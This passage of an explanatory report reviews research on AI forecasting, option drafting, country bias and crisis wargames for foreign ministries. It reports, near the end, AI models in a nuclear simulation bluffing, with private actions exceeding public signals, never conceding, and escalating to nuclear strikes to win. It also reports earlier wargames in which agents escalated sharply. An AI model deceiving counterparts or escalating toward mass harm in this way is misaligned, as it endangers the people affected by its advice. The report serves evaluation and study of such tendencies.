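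Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objects more strongly in *Not So Fast*. It notes that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also suspects that AI systems lean on market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations cited market trackers. This matters to a foreign ministry because few of its questions have an active betting market to copy. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

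Metaculus' tournaments answer some of these objections, since people and AI systems face the same new questions in the same season. In the spring round, ten professional forecasters had three days per question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the AI systems ("bots") had an hour and a half and could not see them. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

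so a negative average favours the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 the best bots scored −20.03, which means that they gave what actually happened roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, a difference of about a quarter of one percent, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals lead "by a large margin" fits the 2025 rounds but not these.

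*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the professionals keep some advantage as individuals, having taken the top four places in Wilson's combined ranking for the summer. AI agents did better in the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete.

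These contests use questions about the future, which rules out temporal leakage. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that earlier papers claiming AI had outperformed superforecasters used questions that had already resolved.

A ministry should therefore have a good AI system forecast every suitable question and keep its best people on the important ones. Combining more systems does not necessarily improve the forecasts. The ten best bots together almost matched the professionals in the summer, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

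### Alarms for rare events

Most months bring no invasion or coup, and this makes even a good warning system wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose that an attack follows in 2% of cases. The system catches 80% of the attacks, and it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no attack comes. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
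| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is right is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

An alarm of this kind still raises the chance of an attack sevenfold, from 2% to 14%, which is a good reason to task a satellite or call an ambassador. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise it to about 57%, but two systems that read the same news reports are not independent. Officials who treat each alarm as a certainty, forecasting 100% after every alarm and 0% otherwise, get a Brier score of 0.102, more than five times as bad as the 0.0196 they would get by forecasting 2% every time. Forecasting 14% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise scores 0.0177, slightly better than forecasting 2%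 every time.

Real warning models have the same difficulty. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) used data on 22 countries to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. A simple statistical model received eleven measurements of recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's name. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, escalation followed in only 5 of 120 test cases. The model predicted all five, including the escalation in Israel in October 2023, but only 23% of its alarms were right, which implies 17 false alarms.

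Nemkova gave two language models the country's name and the dates instead. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of those 120 cases, so it missed all five escalations. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the English-language press covers little, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. Both models' predictions seem to reflect the type of country rather than what was happening there. Adding recent counts of violent events made their overall results worse.

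Both models are far behind the systems in the 2026 tournaments, which also search for news, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. But an office can easily test its assistant for the same fault by asking about one country in a calm month and a violent one and checking whether the probability changes. It can also run a simple statistical model alongside, as a baseline that any more elaborate system should beat.

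### Limits in foreign policy

Many of the questions a foreign minister asks are harder to score than tournament questions. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) attribute this difficulty to the nature of world politics, where states hide and misrepresent their intentions, people disagree about what happened, and nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy.

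Base rates are very uncertain because there are few comparable cases. If three of ten similar military build-ups ended in attacks, the estimated rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Adding less similar cases narrows that range, but those cases may follow a different pattern.

The neighbour can also react to the forecasting. If its generals learn that the ministry watches trains, they can move tanks by road, or run empty trains until the ministry stops paying attention. The link between rail traffic and attacks then weakens just when the ministry relies on it. Forecasting whether a company will deliver cars on time involves no such opponent, so a good record on business questions may not carry over to forecasting attacks.

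A forecast can also change the event. The ministry's 30% forecast might lead it to issue a joint warning with its allies that persuades the neighbour to withdraw. The forecast would then look like a false alarm, although it helped prevent the attack. The forecast might instead lead the minister to send brigades, which the neighbour could see as a threat and respond to by attacking. The record should therefore state what the forecasters assumed their own government would do, for example "if we take no new steps before 8 April". If the government acts, staff should close that forecast and open a new one.

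Choosing between policies takes a different sort of estimate from predicting an event. Past warnings may be a good sign that an attack is coming simply because governments issue them when the danger is already high. Consider 200 invented build-ups:

| | Attacks after a warning | Attacks without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Serious build-ups | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Routine build-ups | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
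| All build-ups | 18 of 90 (20%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |

Attacks are a fifth less frequent after a warning within each type, but more than twice as frequent in the combined figures. A model trained on the bottom row could forecast attacks fairly well, but a minister who used it to decide whether to issue a warning would draw the wrong conclusion. To avoid this error, analysts must compare cases that were equally dangerous beforehand, which they can do only for dangers that someone recorded.

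Staff can ask for separate forecasts of the chance of a crossing if the ministry protests privately, issues the joint warning, or sends the brigades. This brings hidden disagreements into the open. But the minister will choose only one option, so staff can score only one of the three forecasts against what happens. The ministry can partly make up for this by also forecasting the steps by which an option should work, such as whether the allies will sign the warning within 48 hours and whether the neighbour will then agree to talks.

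## Drawing up and comparing options

Forecasting the effect of each option helps little if the best option is missing from the list. None of the minister's three options in the troop build-up, for example, involved asking a neutral state to send observers to the exercise. A language model can suggest ten more ideas in a minute, but someone then has to find out which would work.

### A procedure for options

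People have to supply the aims and limits. The ministry might aim to keep the neighbour's troops on their own side of the border and to retain its allies' support. The limits rule out certain actions, such as breaking a treaty or calling up reservists without parliament's consent. The officer writes both into the prompt, adds what the ministry does not know, and tells the model to list any further questions before it drafts anything.

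The officer then asks for five or six options that differ in kind, since three sizes of troop deployment are one option. One option should be to take no new steps, which gives staff a baseline for comparison.

Military planners have standard criteria for a sound option, which Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024) includes in its prompt. A plan should be feasible within the available time, space and resources, acceptable (the advantage justifies the cost and risk), suitable for achieving the objective, and clearly distinct from the other plans. These criteria work for diplomats too. However, the prompt tells the model to explain why its plan is feasible, so the model may justify even a bad plan. It is safer to ask separately how each option could fail.

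For the invented case, the results might look like this:

| Option | Legality | Means | Neighbour's likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new steps | No obstacle | None needed | Carries on, and may take silence for consent |
| Private protest | No obstacle | The ambassador, today | Repeats that it is an exercise |
| Joint public warning | No obstacle | Three allies must sign | Denounces it, and may find it harder to back down |
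| Neutral observers | Neighbour must consent | A willing third state, about a week | Refuses, or admits them to a few sites |
| Two brigades to the border | Treaty requires seven days' notice | Leaves one brigade near the capital | Sends more troops of its own |

A lawyer should check the legal column and the defence staff should check the means, because a model can invent a treaty clause as easily as a brigade number. The predicted replies are guesses, and the ministry can test the most dangerous ones in a wargame.

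Finally, staff compare the options against the aims they set at the start. The model can help fill in the comparison table and point out gaps, but staff don't ask it which option is best. That depends on the minister's priorities, such as how much speed matters relative to allied unity, and the model would have to assume those priorities to rank the options.

### Speed and quality of machine-made plans

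The US Air Force has tested algorithms that draft plans in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the second, DASH-2, algorithms generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that, for the foreseeable future, a person would still have to check that the plans were viable.

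Checking AI-generated options could take a long time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. A batch of 300 would contain about 90 invalid plans at 70%, and still 30 at 90%. An officer who spent a minute checking each plan would need five hours per problem. It makes more sense for a ministry to ask for six options and examine them properly.

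In DASH-3, the machines also produced better options than people did. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. People took around 19 minutes to produce their options, while the machines took less than a minute and accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The team saw no hallucinations, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

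The Air Force published these scores about its own programme, and Colonel John Ohlund, who announced them, directs the team that ran the experiments. The scores also compare the best machine with people in general. It would have been fairer to compare the best machine with the best human team, or the average machine with people in general. The results would be more convincing if outside judges had scored the plans without knowing whether people or software had made them. Even so, the machine's lead is large, and it is plausible for this kind of task because software can calculate fuel and flying time. Software cannot calculate in the same way whether an ally will sign a warning, so the results are stronger evidence about the "means" column of the ministry's table than about the neighbour's reply.

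An earlier test used a computer game to score the plans. Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, gave versions of GPT-4 excerpts from military doctrine, a description of a river with four bridges, and a list of units. The models planned an attack across the river in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The game gave ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The best version, which included human corrections, scored 3.4% below a human expert on average.

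The models' plans also lost more friendly units than the expert did. This may be partly because the expert could give new orders throughout the battle, while the models gave one set at the start. The scoring did little to discourage losses, since trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit left the score unchanged. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, so the game did not test the plans against an opponent who adapts.

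### Advice without questions

Experts have to grade diplomatic advice by how well it follows good practice, because nobody can run a peace plan 50 times in a game. In June 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an international organisation that works on peace and reconciliation, gave six models three situations drawn from its work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten criteria, according to IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025). The average score was 27 out of 100, below the pass mark of 50. Gemini scored highest, with 37.8.

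The models did worst at asking for the information they needed, averaging 0.1 out of 10 for questions about the user's goals and 0.2 for questions about the context. Several asked only whether the user wanted a draft statement or manifesto. One advised the user to form a multi-ethnic coalition and contact Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo, without asking whether this was safe or timely. Another told a civic leader in an active conflict zone to "stay visible" but did not warn that this could be fatal. A mediator would have started by asking about the user's safety and surroundings.

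IFIT then tried to fix this by putting a paragraph of instructions, based on its scoring criteria, before two of the three situations. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT went from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, while the other four models still failed. The score for asking about context rose from 0.18 to 4.65. The instructions in effect told the models how they would be scored, so the gain overstates how much their judgement improved. But an officer can give a model the same instructions, and a question about the ministry's aims is still useful if the model asks it because it was told to.

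A year later, IFIT retested the same six assistants on the original three situations. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1. ChatGPT now came first with 47.0, Gemini fell to 30.6, and none of the six passed. A year of development had therefore added about ten points to the average, less than the paragraph of instructions had added in 2025.

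The scores measure whether the advice followed professional practice as IFIT defines it, not whether it would have worked. IFIT tested each model on only three situations, so small differences in score mean little. The 2025 tests also used free versions of the assistants, according to IFIT's *AI on the Frontline*, so a ministry with better models might get better answers.

### What negotiators wanted

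Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with governments and armed groups for access to people in need, often have no use for a recommendation. For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 negotiators and then watched 18 others prepare for negotiations using anonymised real cases. Each of the 18 spent 20 minutes on one case with ChatGPT and 20 minutes on another with a tool the researchers had built on GPT-4o. Ten pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT, hoping for a complete result in one go.

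The researchers' tool first summarised what the two sides agreed and disagreed about. For each issue, it then arranged the possible outcomes along a line that showed both sides' limits. A side's "bottom line" is the point at which it would rather walk away, and its "red line" is the point at which a compromise would violate its core principles or carry an unacceptable risk. The user could pick an outcome and get an editable table of its short-term and long-term risks to field staff, local communities and others, with ways to reduce them.

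The negotiators liked being able to explore options in this way. One objected to ChatGPT's instructions: "when it says prioritize and avoid, that's up to me to decide". This negotiator might accept more risk when more lives were at stake, and less if another solution could turn up. Participants also complained that ChatGPT did not point out when the file lacked important information. In a hostage case, it gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers.

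These are the participants' opinions about the two tools, and nobody measured whether either led to better negotiations. The participants all used ChatGPT first, so practice may have helped them with the second case. They were fairly relaxed about hallucinations because they routinely check information with colleagues, but several worried that novices would trust the output too much. That worry applies to a ministry where junior staff write the first draft.

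In the invented case, staff could use the tool's layout to set out a range of wordings for the joint warning, from an expression of concern to a threat of sanctions, and mark where each ally would refuse to sign and where the neighbour would probably break off talks. The minister would then see which wordings were workable, without a machine having chosen one.

### Which options models favour

Even a ministry that never asks its model for a recommendation needs to know which way the model leans, because this could affect which options it drafts and how favourably it describes them. The simplest way to find out is to have the model choose between options.

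CSIS and the company Scale AI tested seven models on a large scale. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers.

The models differed most on escalation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were relatively restrained, while Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more often. The 70B version of Llama recommended force far less often than the 8B version, so one model's results are weak evidence of how another will behave, even within the same family.

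The advice also depended on which country received it. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Advice on cooperation varied less between countries. Every model recommended cooperation to all five more than 75% of the time, but China, India and Russia generally received more uncooperative advice than the United States and Britain.

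CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the difference in escalation to the training data. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since states with different allies and armed forces should not always do the same thing. The benchmark shows that an official in London and one in Beijing could describe the same crisis to the same model and get different advice. It cannot establish which models give the best advice, because, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, its questions have no objectively correct answers.

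A second experiment looked at which facts push a model towards war. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, wrote five scenarios based on 21st-century conflicts and varied seven facts in each. Every fact had two possible values, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations per scenario and 640 versions in total. GPT-4o mini read each version 100 times and rated its support for invading, or for intervening, from 0 to 100. The average was 35. Changing one fact at a time had these effects:

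| Change in the briefing | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Public support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation goes from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
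| Window of opportunity goes from stable to closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin concludes that public support and the chance of victory affect the model's answers much more than any of the harms do. This ranking depends partly on the values in the table. Military deaths rise at least tenfold, but civilian deaths may only double, so the smaller effect of civilian deaths does not prove that the model gives them less weight.

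The paper's further claim that the results are remarkably consistent across models is hard to accept. Four other models rated one scenario, an invasion to keep a neighbouring country out of a rival alliance. GPT-4o's average score was 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39.1. Public support and the chance of victory were the two strongest influences for only two of the five models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A better chance of victory made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less willing to invade. The method is more useful to a ministry than the ranking, since staff can change one fact in their own briefing and see how much the recommendation changes.

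### Limits of a fixed menu

In one of the CSIS scenarios, a state wants to overturn a border treaty that leaves valuable resources on the other side. The model can advise the state to accept the treaty or to send troops into the disputed area. It cannot propose arbitration or an offer to share the resources, although a diplomat would probably think of those first.

The options offered also affect what a model appears to prefer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models with two options, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it chose that most of the time. All seven models were less likely to recommend a large intervention when a smaller one was available. If an office drafts a mild option, a drastic one and one in between, a model may therefore recommend the middle one regardless of the facts.

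A model given a fixed list of options also cannot request missing information, combine two options or make the second step depend on the neighbour's reply. The leanings found this way are real, but they may not hold when the model drafts its own options or when a crisis unfolds over several turns.

Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments. In *Poli-Bias* (August 2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues tested newer ones and let them write full answers. The researchers described violations of international law by one country against another, then swapped the two names and changed nothing else. Seven models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, gave each act a legal classification, rated its severity, and argued each side's case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the answers in each of the 5,600 pairs and scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly they treated the two countries.

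Long answers always differ a little, so the researchers used controls to find out how much of the unevenness came from the countries' names. The controls were pairs of invented countries and real pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were more uneven about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller Qwen3.5 model. In 22% of the pairs from the main study, that Qwen3.5 model rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other.

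The judge was itself a model, so its own bias could have affected the results. However, a second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order, and hiding the country names from the judge made little difference. The study shows that country names still affect how newer models describe identical acts. It does not show whether current models still recommend force more readily to Britain than to China, because it covers only freely downloadable models and tests legal analysis instead of policy advice.

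### Checking a model for leanings

A ministry can run a similar check on the model it actually uses. Staff write a set of short cases with four or five options each, and for this test only they make the model choose. They then put each case to it again with one thing changed:

- They swap the country names, so that the neighbour is now the one asking for advice and every other fact stays the same.
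- They reverse the order of the options.
- They reword the question without changing its meaning.

Planners also need to ask the identical question twice to see how much a model's answers vary by chance. A study by Abboud and colleagues shows why this baseline matters, since rewording only the opening sentence produced substantial differences between answers.

The counts below are invented. They show what staff might find with 60 cases:

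| Second version of the question | Recommendation changed | To a more forceful option | To a less forceful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 | 3 |
| Reworded | 9 of 60 (15%) | 5 | 4 |
| Options reversed | 15 of 60 (25%) | 8 | 7 |
| Country names swapped | 21 of 60 (35%) | 4 | 17 |

The rewording made little difference, since nine changes are not many more than the six that occurred by chance. Reversing the options had a larger effect, but the changes went in both directions. Staff should check whether the model switched to whichever option was now listed first. If so, it favours the first item on a list, and they can avoid the problem by asking about one option at a time.

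The name swap is more worrying because 17 of the 21 changes went the same way. If each change were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This model recommends force more readily to the ministry's own country than to the neighbour in the same position, so it would tend to push the minister towards sending the brigades.

Before concluding that the model is biased, staff should check whether the country names brought in relevant facts. If only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons or a defence treaty, the advice perhaps ought to change. Staff can write such facts into the case and run it a third time with invented country names. If the advice to the invented country is as mild as the advice to the neighbour, the name of the ministry's own country is probably making the advice more forceful. Refusing only one version also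 counts as a change, because the model is then helping one side and not the other. Consistency alone is not enough, though. GPT-OSS-120B scored as one of the most even-handed models in *Poli-Bias* partly because it refused both versions of many questions.

If the leaning persists, staff can replace the country names with letters when they ask for options, and add back only the relevant facts. They lose some of the model's information about the real countries this way, and the model may still recognise a famous dispute. They should also repeat the whole check whenever the supplier changes the model, because the new one may lean the other way.

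## Testing options in simulated crises

The ministry's table of options lists one likely reply from the neighbour for each, but a crisis would not stop after one exchange. If the ministry sends two brigades and the neighbour answers with three, the minister has to choose again, with less time and only one brigade left near the capital. A wargame lets staff play through several such exchanges before any troops move.

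### Why planners play wargames

Governments use wargames to train people and to answer questions, as Panda and Reddie (2026) explain in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Both study nuclear crises, where games are attractive because there has been no nuclear war between states to learn from. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might not mention in an interview. In the debrief, they explain why they made their choices, including why they ignored a piece of intelligence, for example. When staff play a game only once or twice, these explanations can be more useful than the result.

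A language model can play the adversary while officers play their own side. Its moves then only have to be plausible and occasionally surprising, since the officers can argue about each one. Models can also play every role, which lets staff run the same game hundreds of times. This use is far more demanding, because if staff want to know how often a build-up ends in war, the models have to make each choice about as often as the real leaders would. Most published experiments use models in every role.

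Panda and Reddie would rather have models help human players. A model could write the scenario, prepare answers to players' likely questions, suggest how the adversary might respond, and sort through hundreds of pages of debrief notes. Most of this work does not require the model to imitate a leader.

### Early games and a cheap correction

Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024. Each game had eight "nation agents" running on one of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2), according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the rest of the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. The games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and lasted 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear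 attack, and another language model described the consequences each evening.

All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tension over the course of a game. In rare cases, the games ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model that had not gone through the usual training to give answers that people rate highly. Developers have replaced all of these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

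Elbaum and Panter thought that the alarm over these results was premature. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its temperature (the randomness of its word choices) or its instructions. They ran each version ten times. The score averages the escalation points for each country's actions:

| Change to the set-up | Average score | Reduction |
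|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model first writes about balancing its aims against the risk of a bad response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version, but less steeply. The instruction to write about de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions from about six across the ten original games to none.

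These are large effects for a change of a few dozen words, although they come from a single model. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so escalation may have fallen partly because countries gave in. Less escalation also doesn't make a wargame more realistic. If the real neighbour is reckless, telling the agent playing it to think about de-escalation will make sending the brigades look safer than it is. Elbaum and Panter accept that escalation is sometimes desirable, and recommend giving each agent documents that match the doctrine of the country it plays.

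### Models compared with human players

To test whether a simulated player is realistic, researchers have to give people the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with national security experts. The first version of the study covered 107 players, and the latest covers 214 players in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. It then learned that the president had used the weapon and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and had to recommend a response.

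For the comparison, a single model wrote out the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then stated the team's choices. GPT-3.5's choices showed no statistically significant difference from the experts' on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4's on ten and GPT-4o's on nine. These results do not establish agreement, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected.

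The models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. They were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

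The more serious problem for a planner is that the models could not play different people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. The simulated discussions also had a "farcical harmony", with little real exchange between the players. A ministry would have learned little from these models about how a cautious or a reckless general would respond to its brigades.

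Newer models have not settled the matter. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six of them with MBA students at American universities who had played four training simulations. Three concerned tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and between the United States, China and Taiwan, and the fourth a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students each played one government or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political choice per round. The table gives the share of decisions on which each model chose the same action as the students:

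| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. Four models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

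Part of this drop probably comes from the set-up. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while each model had to choose for both rounds and every country in response to a single prompt. The models therefore made their second-round choices without knowing what the other players had done. The study also has only one human answer per decision, so it cannot show how often two groups of students would have agreed. The human players were all students, and ministers may choose differently.

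Models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations, however, mostly emphasised stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues think this could limit the models' ability to represent leaders who reason mainly in terms of power. A model playing the neighbour's general staff might make a hostile move but justify it in terms of stability and cooperation, which would be poor practice for officers learning to interpret the real general staff's behaviour.

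### A nuclear tournament

The models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reasoned much more adversarially. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One power had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Each turn, the model on each side assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action that it actually took. Neither side saw the other's current move. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. It chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to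 a nuclear attack on cities.

Claude's actions matched its signals about 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. At low levels of tension, 84% of Claude's actions matched. In the range where nuclear posturing and threats began, 70% of its actions went further than it had signaled. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. After actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to launching strikes, opponents reduced their own level of escalation only 25% of the time.

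Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The results in these games were very different. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins were:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

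GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage, but it could escalate suddenly as a deadline approached. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

The percentages come from four to eight games each, so the exact rates mean little. GPT-5.2's change is still too large to dismiss, since its typical peak escalation also rose, from deploying nuclear weapons to threatening cities. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and some of those also threatened the country's survival. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario, though he thinks time is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

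A simpler experiment supports him. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose between attacking and doing nothing for up to ten periods. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being passive under attack, and mutual peace was better than mutual war. When the players did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew that it would last ten periods, and nothing else was changed, every game ended in an attack.

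The models' reasoning followed backward induction. In the final period, attacking is better whatever the other side does, because nobody can retaliate later. Both sides can foresee this, so neither gains by keeping the peace in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

### How the rules shape the results

In Chupilkin's 320 games, played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, the outcome depended heavily on how the game was designed. Adding a third player raised the share of games ending in conflict from 65% to 81%. Letting two players exchange non-binding public messages lowered it to 42.5%. A planner who left communication between two governments out of a simulation could therefore make war look much more likely, even without changing how either leader was modelled.

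Payne's rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The victory conditions did not mention lives lost. In one scenario, the models were warned that their country would lose its allies if it backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action". The absence of concessions is less surprising under these rules, because a side that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return.

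*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a similar, older idea about wargames. *Emery's hypothesis* is that abstract, computer-assisted games escalate more because they hide the death and suffering war causes.

The rules also included accidents. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only make an action more forceful. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Payne also reports this but still counts both cases among GPT-5.2's results.

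The most widely quoted figure is that 95% of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. It counts every choice at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two higher options that are threats, so it may slightly overstate actual use. It also says little about how often the models made such choices. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore 31 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of reaching that level, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

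1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96

or about 96%. The LessWrong critique reports that even the most aggressive model made such choices at most 11% of the time. Both figures can be right, but "95% of games" sounds like a model that reaches for nuclear weapons every turn.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting steered the models. He replies that a recognisable setting lets them use what they know about strategy, that each played both countries, and that they behaved very differently in identical circumstances. These differences show that the setting did not dictate every move, but the rules could still have pushed all three models upwards from different starting points.

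It is also difficult to use a model to simulate a particular leader. Payne described one president as cautious and the other as inclined to take risks, yet each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Lamparth and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models. If a ministry asked Claude to play a neighbouring country's general staff, the results might mostly reflect Claude's own style.

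### From playing a leader to giving advice

None of these experiments directly shows what a model would recommend to a minister. In Payne's games, the model had to win, and its choice took effect at once. An adviser answers someone who can ask for alternatives or reject the advice, and who may care more about avoiding war than winning a dispute. Lamparth and colleagues' game comes closer, because its players advised a president, but the models were imitating a team of people.

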